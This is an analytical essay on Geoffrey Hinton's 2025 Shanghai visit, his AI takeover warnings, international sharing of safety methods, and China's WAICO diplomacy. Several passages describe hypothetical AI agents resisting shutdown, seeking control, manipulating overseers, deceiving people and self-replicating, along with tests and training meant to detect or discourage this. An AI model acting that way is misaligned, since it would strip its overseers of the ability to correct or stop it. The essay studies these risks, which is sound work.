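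Hinton's work belongs to the biological tradition, and in Bristol he used a tiny language model from 1985 to connect two theories of meaning. One theory is that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, and the other is that its meaning is a set of features, so that "cat" and "dog" are similar because they share many features. Hinton's model learned features for each word and used them to predict the next word, and the relations between words followed from the features. Large language models do much the same with far more words and features.

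In Shanghai, Hinton concluded that people process language much as language models do. TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports that he saw a similarity even in their mistakes, since chatbots invent facts and people recalling distant events fill in details that never happened. The rest of his argument depends on this comparison because it treats people and language models as similar thinkers on different hardware.

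Digital hardware makes it easier for AI systems to share what they learn. Engineers can run a thousand exact copies of a model and give each copy different documents to read. Each copy computes how its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, should change. The engineers then average the changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one learns from all the documents. People can't do this because the strengths of one person's neural connections are useful only in that person's brain. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and a student has to reconstruct the knowledge from them. A hundred-letter English sentence conveys about a hundred bits of information, while copies of a large model can exchange changes to billions of weights at once.

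Digital systems need a lot of energy for this, as the audience in Beijing heard in 2023. Hinton (2023) wrote in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract for his MIT lecture, that they also need precise manufacturing. In Shanghai he said that digital intelligence would be superior to biological intelligence if energy were no constraint.

At another Shanghai conference in September, Richard Sutton, who also spoke at WAIC that year, predicted an "era of experience" in which AI systems would learn continually because they were starting to reach the limits of human data, according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). This is a reason to think the advantage will grow, since copies that learn from different experiences would have more to pool. But averaging works only while the copies stay nearly identical, so it helps one company's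 model and not AI systems in general. Averaging lets such a model gather knowledge quickly, but that alone does not answer LeCun's 2023 complaint that current models miss most of what people know about the physical world.

Hinton then turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for people. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him as saying that agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and will seek more control to do so. Nobody has to program these drives. Suppose an agent's only task is to keep a company's website running. The website may fail if someone switches the agent off, so staying on helps the agent complete its task. Extra passwords, computers and money would also help. Specialists call this reasoning instrumental convergence, and it applies to almost any goal. It applies less well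 to a chatbot that answers a question and stops, because the argument depends on a system that plans ahead and pursues its goal persistently.

Hinton thought that switching off a misbehaving agent would fail because, as he had said in Beijing, a much more intelligent system could manipulate the people in charge. In Shanghai, he compared those people to three-year-olds dealing with adults.

Hinton compared humanity to someone who keeps a tiger cub as a pet. The cub is cute, but the owner has to be sure that it will not kill anyone when it grows up, either by training it not to attack or by getting rid of it. Hinton said that people could not get rid of AI, which leaves training as the only option. TMTPost's explanation for why people could not get rid of AI was its importance to healthcare, education and climate science.

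The tiger cub comparison makes the choice look narrower than it is. A cub grows whether its owner likes it or not, but AI systems become more capable because companies spend money on improving them. Governments could therefore slow that growth as well as work on making the systems safe. The comparison is also too gloomy in one respect, because a tiger is born with its instincts, while developers shape an AI system's behaviour from the beginning, though imperfectly.

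Hinton also proposed that AI safety institutes in different countries form an international network and develop ways of training AI to be benevolent. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he suggested that each country do this research on its own and share the results with everyone. He expected governments to agree because "people cooperate when interests are aligned." He thought no government wanted AI to take over, though he did not expect them always to work together against dangerous uses of AI.

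His network would require less of governments than Altman's plan for an agency like the IAEA. Members would only have to publish the safety methods that worked, so a country could join without admitting inspectors to its data centres or revealing its best model. But there would be no way to check whether members used the methods they received. The verifiable limits in the Shanghai Consensus would help to fill that gap.

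### The conversation with Zhou Bowen

On the day of the keynote, Hinton also spoke with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, at a session on the frontiers of science in Shanghai's Xuhui district. He said that multimodal chatbots, which handle images or sound as well as text, were already conscious, as Zhang reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (2025). He argued that people can use a word correctly while holding a completely wrong theory of how it works. On this view, people's confidence that machines are not conscious may come from a mistaken theory of what consciousness is.

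Many scientists and philosophers reject the conclusion that chatbots are conscious, but Hinton's warning about control does not depend on it. The agent that looks after a website has the same reasons to keep running whether or not it feels anything.

Pandaily reports that Hinton received a standing ovation when he joined a discussion after his keynote. He advised young scientists to look for areas where they think everyone else is wrong. He also praised AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, as an early sign of what AI could do for science.

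Zhou also spoke at the session, arguing that safety should improve in step with capability. He calls this principle the "45-degree law", after the diagonal line on a graph of safety against capability. He proposed five levels of AI with a safety standard for each, and presented SafeWork, his laboratory's collection of safety projects. Concordia AI, which co-wrote one of the projects, describes them in its recap of the conference. The projects could be used to test Hinton's proposal on real research.

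### Can countries share safety and keep intelligence?

China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) quotes Hinton's central claim that the techniques for training a benevolent AI, one that does not want to take control from people, "may be moderately independent" of those that make AI smarter. This wording presents the idea as a hypothesis and allows for a good deal of overlap between the two sets of techniques. Some accounts dropped these qualifications. Pandaily, for example, went straight to the conclusion that countries reluctant to share methods for making AI more intelligent should be willing to share methods for making it safer.

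The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for managing the risks of advanced AI illustrates how safety work can be separated from work on capability. It sets warning signs and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines. The laboratory also published a technical report on tests of 18 leading models. To test for self-replication, researchers can put a model on a sealed computer with access to its own files, give it a task and record whether it copies the files elsewhere. A laboratory in another country could repeat this test on its own model without exchanging any weights. It would learn whether its model was dangerous, but not how to make the model better at mathematics or programming.

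Hinton was talking about training good behaviour as well as testing for bad behaviour. Safety training can sometimes be separated from capabilities too. For example, a developer could write thousands of exercises in which an operator tells an agent to stop halfway through a job, then reward the agent for stopping promptly and penalise it for delaying, arguing or hiding its work. If the developer published the exercises, a rival could use them to teach its own agent to accept interruption without making it better at the job. Nobody knows whether a much more capable system would still stop when the stakes were real, or would only have learned to pass the exercises.

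SafeWork-R1, another of the laboratory's projects, shows how one method can improve both safety and capability. The laboratory trained this model, which reasons about text and images, for safety with reinforcement learning, which rewards highly rated answers. It claims that the training gave the model abilities in safety reasoning and self-reflection. A model that checks its reasoning before it answers is safer because it may notice that a request is harmful, but it may also notice an error in a proof or a bug in a program. A company that receives the whole training system can replace the safety ratings with ratings for correct mathematics and use the rest unchanged.

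Whether sharing a safety method also makes a rival's AI more capable therefore depends largely on how much of the method is shared. SafeWork-R1's developers could publish their safety examples and ratings without the training system that uses them. A rival with its own training system would then gain mostly safety, while a rival without one would gain little safety or capability. Sharing safety without capability is easiest between countries that already have strong laboratories, such as the United States and China, which also have the most to fear from each other's progress.

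Zhou's 45-degree law suggests that safety methods will be harder to share for the most advanced systems. He argued that an AI able to outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields would be safe only if it could reflect on its own behaviour as it evolves. If he is right, the safety methods for such a system will themselves be advanced capabilities. Researchers may also be able to develop them only on systems of that kind, so publishing the methods could reveal how the systems work. Hinton's suggestion that every country experiment on its own models reduces this problem, since a laboratory could publish its methods and keep the model secret. A rival might still learn a good deal from the methods.

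A government could accept that safety and capability are completely separate and still refuse to share safety methods. Armies and banks hesitate to rely on AI agents that might ignore instructions. A method that made agents trustworthy would remove that hesitation, so a rival that received it could put its most powerful systems to work sooner and become stronger without more capable AI. Separating safety methods from capability methods more carefully would not resolve this objection, because the rival's advantage comes from safety itself.

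The best reply is that a rival's AI is less dangerous if the rival controls it than if nobody does. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who also signed the Shanghai Consensus, made the point with a nuclear comparison in an interview with Euronews (2025) two months before the conference. He said that rival governments have no interest in nuclear accidents happening in each other's countries. However, help with reactor safety gives a rival little extra power, while help with AI safety might give it a lot, so a government would have to weigh the danger of a stronger rival against the danger of uncontrolled AI.

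Whether a country should share a safety method depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose sharing lowers the chance of a takeover by *r*, and the country would lose *L* in a takeover and *C* by helping a rival. Sharing is worthwhile when *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. If a shared method cut a 10 per cent risk by a tenth, *r* would be one in a hundred, and refusing would make sense only if the government valued its lead over a rival at more than a hundredth of everything it has. For a government that put the risk at one in ten thousand, *r* would be a thousand times smaller and refusing would look sensible. Hinton said that all countries want to prevent a takeover, which is surely true, but his plan depends on officials believing his warning, because they will give up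 an advantage only if they think a takeover could happen.

Sharing also requires some trust that the other side's methods work and that it uses them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong suggests that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere could agree on what to test and how to run independent checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Dong admits that politics would remain, since countries would still argue about where to place red lines and where the test data came from.

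Researchers had already begun to sort safety topics by whether competitors could agree on them. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference there earlier in 2025, aims to identify safety research that people broadly agree is valuable. Its topics include more accurate assessments of AI models and tests for dangerous behaviour, such as operating outside human control. Such a list is a more practical guide to sharing than a general claim about independence, because negotiators can discuss each topic separately.

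### Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio at the conference

Russell was as worried about control as Hinton but focused on the race between developers, as he had in Beijing in 2023. Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*, reports that he wanted to reduce the "arms race mentality" in which everyone tries to build superintelligent machines first, so that developers could concentrate on keeping control of their systems. He called AI that people can trust to act safely in their long-term interest "the only technology that has value".

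His point exposes a weakness in Hinton's plan. A company that receives a good safety method still has to spend time and computing power on it, and a company in a race has a reason not to. Hinton has suggested that developers devote at least a third of their computing resources to keeping AI aligned with human intentions, but no network of institutes could make them do so. Slowing the race would make it easier for them to use what the network produced, so the two proposals work better together.

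Russell also warned that investment in AI was so large that a bubble could burst if profits did not come quickly. He said that if AGI replaced most intellectual work, many educated people could lose their jobs, and society would struggle in the short term because the incentives that had kept it stable for centuries would weaken. He thought people might develop new social structures and forms of education in the longer term.

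Bengio gave a keynote at the main forum, which Concordia AI counted among the speeches that emphasised safety. That afternoon, four Turing Award winners, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and the American computer scientist David Patterson, attended a plenary session on AI development and safety. The new China AI Safety and Development Association organised the session. The association is a group of leading Chinese institutions that presents itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Shanghai Consensus contains Bengio's most detailed position from that week. He also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, which the Singapore conference used as the basis for its list of research topics.

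### The reception in China and abroad

Hinton's warnings spread quickly on Chinese social media, according to Pandaily. Chinese reporters summed them up with the idiom *yang hu wei huan* (养虎为患), to raise a tiger and suffer for it. Chinese readers already knew the phrase, which may have helped his tiger comparison spread more widely than his argument about sharing safety methods.

Journalists emphasized different parts of the speech. Song and Chen opened with the contest between logic and neural networks, under a heading about AI's path from theory to a boom in applications. NetEase led with the danger of AI, writing that urgency had replaced optimism at the conference. In Taiwan, Liang's *Geoffrey Hinton's first China visit* had a headline about whether AI could grow up without turning on people.

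Official accounts gave him a more diplomatic role. Shanghai Municipal Government's *What can we learn from AI empowerment* (2025) presented Hinton, Yao, Mundie and Bengio as pioneers whose insights showed the importance of an international network for AI cooperation and exchanges. Hinton had also wanted a network, but for the narrower purpose of keeping AI under human control. The readout of the safety plenary on the Chinese security site Secrss said that foreign colleagues at WAIC had highly praised Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments. It names none of these colleagues, so it is not evidence that Hinton or Bengio endorsed the commitments.

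Several prominent Chinese researchers voiced similar concerns that week. Yao told Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms, which made safety even more critical (Jin, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, 2025). Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned at the main forum that an AI controlling its own training would develop faster and could go beyond what people can predict and control. According to Concordia AI, Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before. His talk that day included a slide on the subject, so he can hardly have been responding to Hinton. Both cases suggest that the researchers agreed with Hinton more than they were influenced by him.

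In June the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, had called the conference an "early litmus test" of how seriously Chinese leaders took the safety of the most advanced AI. The organisers gave Hinton the main stage and senior officials received him, which met the easier part of that test, but Carnegie's analysts also wanted to see whether concrete commitments followed.

### Maternal instincts

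In Shanghai, Hinton had said that people must train AI to be benevolent, without explaining how. Just over two weeks later, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, he described what he had in mind. Zhang (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*, reports that Hinton criticised Silicon Valley's popular plan to keep AI submissive. He said that much smarter systems would find ways around any restrictions. He wanted developers to give them something like a mother's care for her child.

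At the Beijing conference in 2023, Hinton said he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a much more intelligent one. In Shanghai he gave the example of a baby controlling its mother, because instinct and social pressure make her respond to its needs. He added that an AI with a mother's instinct would not want to lose it, because it would not want people to die.

Instrumental convergence works in people's favor here, because an agent that cares about people has a reason to protect that care from later changes, just as an agent with a harmful goal has a reason to protect that goal. But the same reasoning means that developers would need to get the instinct right before the system became too clever to correct, because a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people could become as permanent as a right one. Hinton acknowledged that the technical details were unclear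 and urged researchers to start working on them immediately.

Maternal care fits Hinton's Shanghai claim fairly well, because a mother can love her child without being brilliant. But caring for people effectively requires understanding what they need, which improves with intelligence, so safety and capability still overlap.

Other speakers at the Las Vegas conference doubted the idea for different reasons. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer-vision scientist who runs the company World Labs, thought it was "the wrong way to frame it". She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, which she said nobody should have to give up. Her objection has some force, since a baby influences its mother but does not decide how the household runs. Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI and now runs the alignment company Softmax, agreed that AI systems were getting stronger quickly and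 would keep trying to deceive people or avoid shutdown, but he preferred a cooperative partnership between people and machines.

*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) describes how Hinton returned to the idea at the end of the year, in a conversation at the T-EDGE conference with Zhao, who chairs the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. She asked whether his work had helped push humanity into a dangerous future. He replied that without him things might have been delayed by "a week or two", so he did not feel very guilty. In Las Vegas he had expressed one regret, that he had thought about getting AI to work but not about safety.

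## The hosts' purposes and the case against taking part

Premier Li Qiang, who spoke before Hinton in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, was mainly concerned that a few countries and companies would keep the benefits of AI for themselves. Hinton's main fear was that machines would take control from people. China has since set up an international organisation based on Li's concern. Much of the case against speaking at the conference is that famous guests lend credibility to that project.

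### AI as a shared good

Li called AI a global public good that should benefit all of humanity, according to the official account of his speech, which Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published in English. He wanted countries to spread existing AI, work together on breakthroughs and agree on common rules as soon as possible. He offered China's experience and products to the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and promised more open-source work. He also said that people must control AI however the technology develops. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", a word that does not appear in the official account.

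Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Open-weight models come close, because a ministry in Laos can download one without leaving less for a company in Shanghai. Computing power is different, because a chip doing one job is unavailable for another. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), cites a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. Li's warning about concentration was therefore reasonable, although China is the second-largest holder.

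Many governments have the same priorities as the hosts. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. A minister from a country with no AI industry could reasonably find Li's offer more useful than Hinton's warning about the tiger cub.

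The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the conference released the same day, turned Li's themes into 13 points. It calls for shared infrastructure, cross-border open-source communities, common technical standards and joint laboratories with developing countries. It also makes the UN the main channel for governing AI, whereas the plan the White House published that week emphasised American leadership in setting standards. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, systems for testing AI, sharing of information about threats and mutual recognition of safety-testing platforms. It sets no deadlines and creates no body to check compliance.

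The plan lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, so inspections of the kind Altman proposed in 2023 are possible only where a government consents to them. It also promises the open flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources without defining the term, so each country can decide for itself what to share. This leaves open which safety methods rivals can safely exchange.

The hosts present foreign scientists as colleagues in this work. When Chen Jining met Hinton, Yao, Schmidt and Mundie two days before the opening, he told them that AI development needed "global wisdom" and encouraged them to use the conference to build closer ties. He also said Shanghai would welcome people from around the world to study, do research and start businesses, so the city was recruiting as well as seeking advice on governance.

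### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

Li made the first formal proposal for WAICO in his speech, with Shanghai as its likely home. Xi Jinping took up the idea later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next Shanghai conference, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the UN Charter and is meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

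None of the 29 signatories is a major Western democracy. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies, so the signatories are not all authoritarian friends of China. Kazakhstan signed only weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supply chains for chips and AI, so at least one government saw no need to choose between Washington and Beijing.

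UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. China wants to be seen as a responsible power, and his approval was more useful for that purpose than a scientist's.

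Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Sudan and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia's government also accepted it that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Ratification and acceptance are better evidence than signatures of how seriously members take WAICO, because a signature mostly signals intent.

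It is less clear what the organisation will do. Thome wrote in August that little was known about it. China's foreign ministry says it will focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official also used the meeting to condemn sanctions and accuse the United States and Israel of using AI in a war against his country. Members can evidently use the organisation to air complaints about the United States, whether or not China intended this.

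Beijing says WAICO is open to everyone. In November, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, invited Washington to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. That month, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a pact to protect sensitive AI technology. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to closed "small circles". The invitation carries little risk for China, since Washington is unlikely to accept and a refusal would support China's claim to be the more open power.

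### The case against lending a name

Analysts critical of the conference mostly discuss China's aims and say little about the guests. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, called WAICO "China's bid to compete with the US on global AI governance". In the same collection, DigiChina's Johanna Costigan wrote that Beijing was openly trying to recruit friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest". Thome called WAIC a vehicle for promoting China's technological might. None of the three argued that Western scientists should stay away. HotAir attacked one speaker, Altman, in 2023, but its objection was to sharing knowledge with the Communist Party.

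No member of Congress is among these critics, but this does not show that Congress approves. Politicians can object in private or criticise the Chinese institutions instead. The US government has, for example, put BAAI, one of the hosts, on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so exports to it require a licence.

The full argument against taking part has to be pieced together from separate objections. The hosts choose the stage and shape the coverage, and a famous guest gives their programme prestige it could not get on its own. The Chinese scientists on stage are less free to answer, so the audience sees agreement where there may be none. The guest then goes home without a commitment from anyone in authority. On this view, the visit reliably benefits the state but does almost nothing for AI safety.

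The claim about coverage is well supported. The four guests at the meeting with Chen spoke in turn, but in the official account they all expressed "admiration" for Shanghai's progress, so a reader cannot tell whether Hinton praised anything.

Chinese state media use foreign approval at other events too. Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026) quoted visitors impressed by China's progress at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, including a first-time guest who thought the country "very advanced in AI". CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), from the state's international broadcaster, presented the views of "global experts" on WAICO three days after the signing.

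But the hosts could not control all the coverage. Hinton's warnings spread on Chinese social media, and Geopolitechs published English transcripts of his keynote and his conversation with Zhou Bowen. People who already followed AI could easily find the warnings, while those who relied on official reports might learn mainly that a Nobel laureate had visited Shanghai and liked it.

The hosts clearly believe that famous guests add to their standing. The Shanghai Municipal Government counted 432 foreign speakers at the 2026 conference and 11 winners of the Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. Its *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) quotes a vice-mayor, Chen Jie, who called the conference "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector". A scientist who gives a technical talk there is therefore also appearing at a diplomatic event.

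It is harder to show that this standing gives China more influence. Thome notes that American representation has declined and that Musk, Schmidt, Hinton and Henry Kissinger were all absent in 2026 (Kissinger died in 2023). WAICO still got its 29 signatures that week, with Xi and Guterres as the main attractions. By the conference's own figures, its online audience grew from about 253 million in 2020 to more than 2 billion in 2024, the year before Hinton came. Governments had other reasons to join, such as training, cheap models and good relations with Beijing. There is no sign that any signed because Hinton had spoken in Shanghai a year earlier.

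The claim about Chinese speakers is true of politics but much less true of science. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America who attended in 2026, wrote in DigiChina's collection that officials and academics "used careful language on stage". Yet Zhou, who runs a state-backed laboratory, publicly told Hinton that he doubted Hinton's central proposal. He asked whether one method could make AI systems benevolent at every level of intelligence. Just as Newton's laws fail near the speed of light, he said, a technique that keeps a weak system benevolent might fail on a much smarter one. Hinton agreed that the techniques would probably have to change as systems improved.

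A political disagreement would have been far riskier for Zhou. A Chinese scientist can criticise American export controls at such a conference, but can hardly ask whether the Communist Party should control a superhuman machine. Li had also told the conference that people must keep control of AI, so when a Chinese speaker agrees with a Western guest on that point, the audience can't tell whether the speaker believes it or is repeating the official line.

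The lack of commitments is the best-supported part of the objection. No account of the 2025 conference reports that the government promised Hinton anything. The Action Plan overlaps with some of what he wanted, such as shared testing and information about threats, but the hosts had written it before he spoke. But governments rarely make promises in exchange for a speech, so this is a better reason to expect little from a keynote than to refuse one. The objection is stronger against executives, because they have more to bargain with than a professor does. The head of OpenAI, for example, could have offered joint research and asked for something in return.

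Even if all these claims were true, the case for a Western scientist refusing would also require showing that the programme that gains from the visit is harmful. Schaefer sees WAICO partly as a way to push the Global South onto China's AI "stack", the chips, models and software that make up a working system. Countries that build their public services on one supplier's technology find it expensive to switch. She adds that China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations were not especially successful, and that she will be convinced only when a broader range of countries joins.

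Costigan doubts that China would put its promises of equality above its political preferences. Taiwan is developing a language model that uses its government's data, Indigenous languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Yet she also thinks that China's offers carry weight in countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of the world. People who expect WAICO to spread dependence on China and Chinese political restrictions to those countries have a strong reason to stay away, while those who expect it to bring useful technology have little reason to regret lending it some prestige.

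### Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt

Critics can also ask whether a guest has business in China, and Musk is the clearest case. When he debated Jack Ma at WAIC in August 2019, Tesla was building a large car factory in Shanghai, and the city government was one of the conference's hosts. According to Thome, the two found common ground on subjects such as AI's effect on population. But Musk took the more alarming view of AI despite Tesla's interests. He said it would become much smarter than the smartest human, while Ma dismissed the idea that machines would control people.

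Musk's video address to the 2023 conference fits the suspicion better. He said that Tesla was close to cars that could drive without human supervision and might get there later that year. China was one of Tesla's largest markets, and the company needed official approval to sell such a feature there, so he was promoting a product to an audience that included his regulators. Musk has kept up his contacts with China, and UA.News reports that he was expected to accompany President Trump to the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

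Listeners have reason to notice what a speaker with a business interest leaves out, even though the interest does not make his claims false. An executive who depends on a government for permits will probably not criticise it at its own conference, but he may still talk about the dangers of AI in general, because those warnings do not single out his hosts.

Schmidt's appearance in 2025 is harder to explain this way. He left the top job at Google in 2011, and neither Geopolitechs nor Thome reports a Chinese investment behind his visit. He had also chaired a US commission on AI and national security that in 2021 urged Washington to stay ahead of China. In a conversation on stage with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, Schmidt said that China and the United States should cooperate to keep AI under human control. He wanted them to discuss what to do if a system sought weapons, copied itself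 or learned without permission. He also cited American research that found AI models would lie and cheat after slight prompting, and proposed training models so that they never learn to do bad things.

His praise of Chinese models was useful to Xinhua. It came after he recalled thinking in 2023 that China had not yet fully recognised AI's potential. Because he had spent years warning Americans about Chinese competition, his praise helped the hosts more than a compliment from someone selling cars would have. Scientists and former officials with no stake in the country can therefore be more useful guests than executives, so the concern about prestige is largely separate from the concern about money.

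### Would staying away be better?

Supporters of taking part reply that those who refuse let others address the audience in their place. The 2026 conference had hundreds of foreign speakers even without Hinton, Musk or Schmidt. If the scientists most worried about AI stayed away, a larger share of the remaining foreign speakers would have commercial interests. A source familiar with Hinton's schedule told Geopolitechs that he had been eager to shape the discussions he joined. According to the newsletter, the conference gave safety an unusual amount of attention for an event of its size.

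This reply is weaker than it was in 2023, because Chinese audiences now hear the same warnings from people at home. Yao and Zheng Nanning both warned about losing control of AI that week in 2025, and Xi mentioned the danger in his speech a year later. A Western guest who only repeats the general warning adds less each year, but one who brings new evidence of how a system deceived its operators, or a safety test that others can repeat, can still offer something a Chinese speaker might not.

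Guests can also say things their hosts would rather not hear. Hinton told a conference full of companies selling AI that keeping a tiger as a pet is rarely a good idea. But in the remarks that Geopolitechs published, neither he nor Schmidt mentioned Chinese censorship or the use of AI to watch minorities in Xinjiang. Hinton came closest when he said that countries would find it hard to cooperate on cyberattacks, lethal weapons or misinformation because their interests differ, but he did not single out China. His warning about machines taking control fit Li's promise that people would stay in charge, so it embarrassed the companies more than the government. The chance to speak out is a good reason to accept an invitation only if the guest intends to use it.

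The other channels for talking to China about AI have limits too. The G7, a group of rich democracies, invited the heads of several AI companies to its summit in June 2026, but China is not a member. Pax Silica exists to protect supply chains from China. The UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva included all 193 member states, but participants at the Brookings discussion cautioned that it had been abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session. Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, but its chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they wanted to avoid politicising its evidence.

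Critics can point to small expert meetings, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, as a better alternative. These meetings produce an agreed text without a trade fair. Hinton took part in one in Shanghai just before the conference, and its participants took their proposals to senior officials. Someone who fully accepted the objection could have advised him to attend the dialogue and skip the keynote. He would still have signed the statement on verifiable limits, which was more specific than anything in his speech.

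He might have lost some access to officials, though. According to the official account of the meeting with Chen, the party secretary received the four men as guests of the conference. A Politburo member may have been willing to meet Hinton anyway, since a Nobel laureate's visit to Shanghai was notable in its own right, but nobody outside the city government can know. The hosts can offer a private meeting as part of a public visit, so a scientist who wants the meeting may have to accept the publicity too.

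## Whether the warnings reached Chinese policy and laboratories

During his 2025 trip, Hinton met a member of the Politburo and a vice minister of science. Whether those meetings were worth the publicity depends on what the officials and their colleagues did in response to his warning.

Outsiders can rarely watch a speech change someone's mind, so they have to infer it. A speech probably had influence if the same idea appears in China after it and not before, if the people using the idea heard the speech or learned of it from someone who did, and if nothing else explains the change equally well. The last condition is hard to meet, because Hinton, Bengio and Altman had been giving the same warnings in newspapers and lectures around the world. An official might have taken up Hinton's fear after reading a translated interview, and Hinton could have had that influence without going to Shanghai.

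### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

The strongest evidence that the warnings reached Chinese policymakers is a speech by Xi Jinping. On 17 July 2026, almost a year after Hinton's keynote, Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time and gave the opening address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Most of it was about growth, open source and help for developing countries, but early on he asked how people should get along with machines that think. The second of his four observations was about safety. He said AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" and governments should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". In the same passage he criticized countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that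 of others, a complaint plainly directed at Washington.

He returned to the subject just before he finished, saying that with AI advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, translated this more literally in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), as saying that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly people must improve their safeguards. Sheehan found the language significantly stronger than usual for a Chinese official, and a striking way to close a speech aimed largely at developing countries and international business.

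Officials did not highlight the speech's line about loss of control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's long summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the line about human control but omits the one about loss of control. The government published the full text in Chinese and English, so it was not hiding the line, but whoever wrote the summary apparently had other priorities.

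Three specialists in the DigiChina forum on the conference read the passage differently. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the concern at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. She was not convinced that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment. She saw the word "inherent" as the best hint that they might, since it could mean that Xi worries about flaws in model design and unpredictable behaviour. But she also pointed to an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal. It suggested a broader idea of human control, in which people should keep their judgement and power in an age of AI, and a superintelligence seizing control is only part of the concern.

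Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or list it among other governance topics, but that Xi had now given it a prominent place. He had also discussed it at greater length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu called this a subtle but meaningful shift and left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic.

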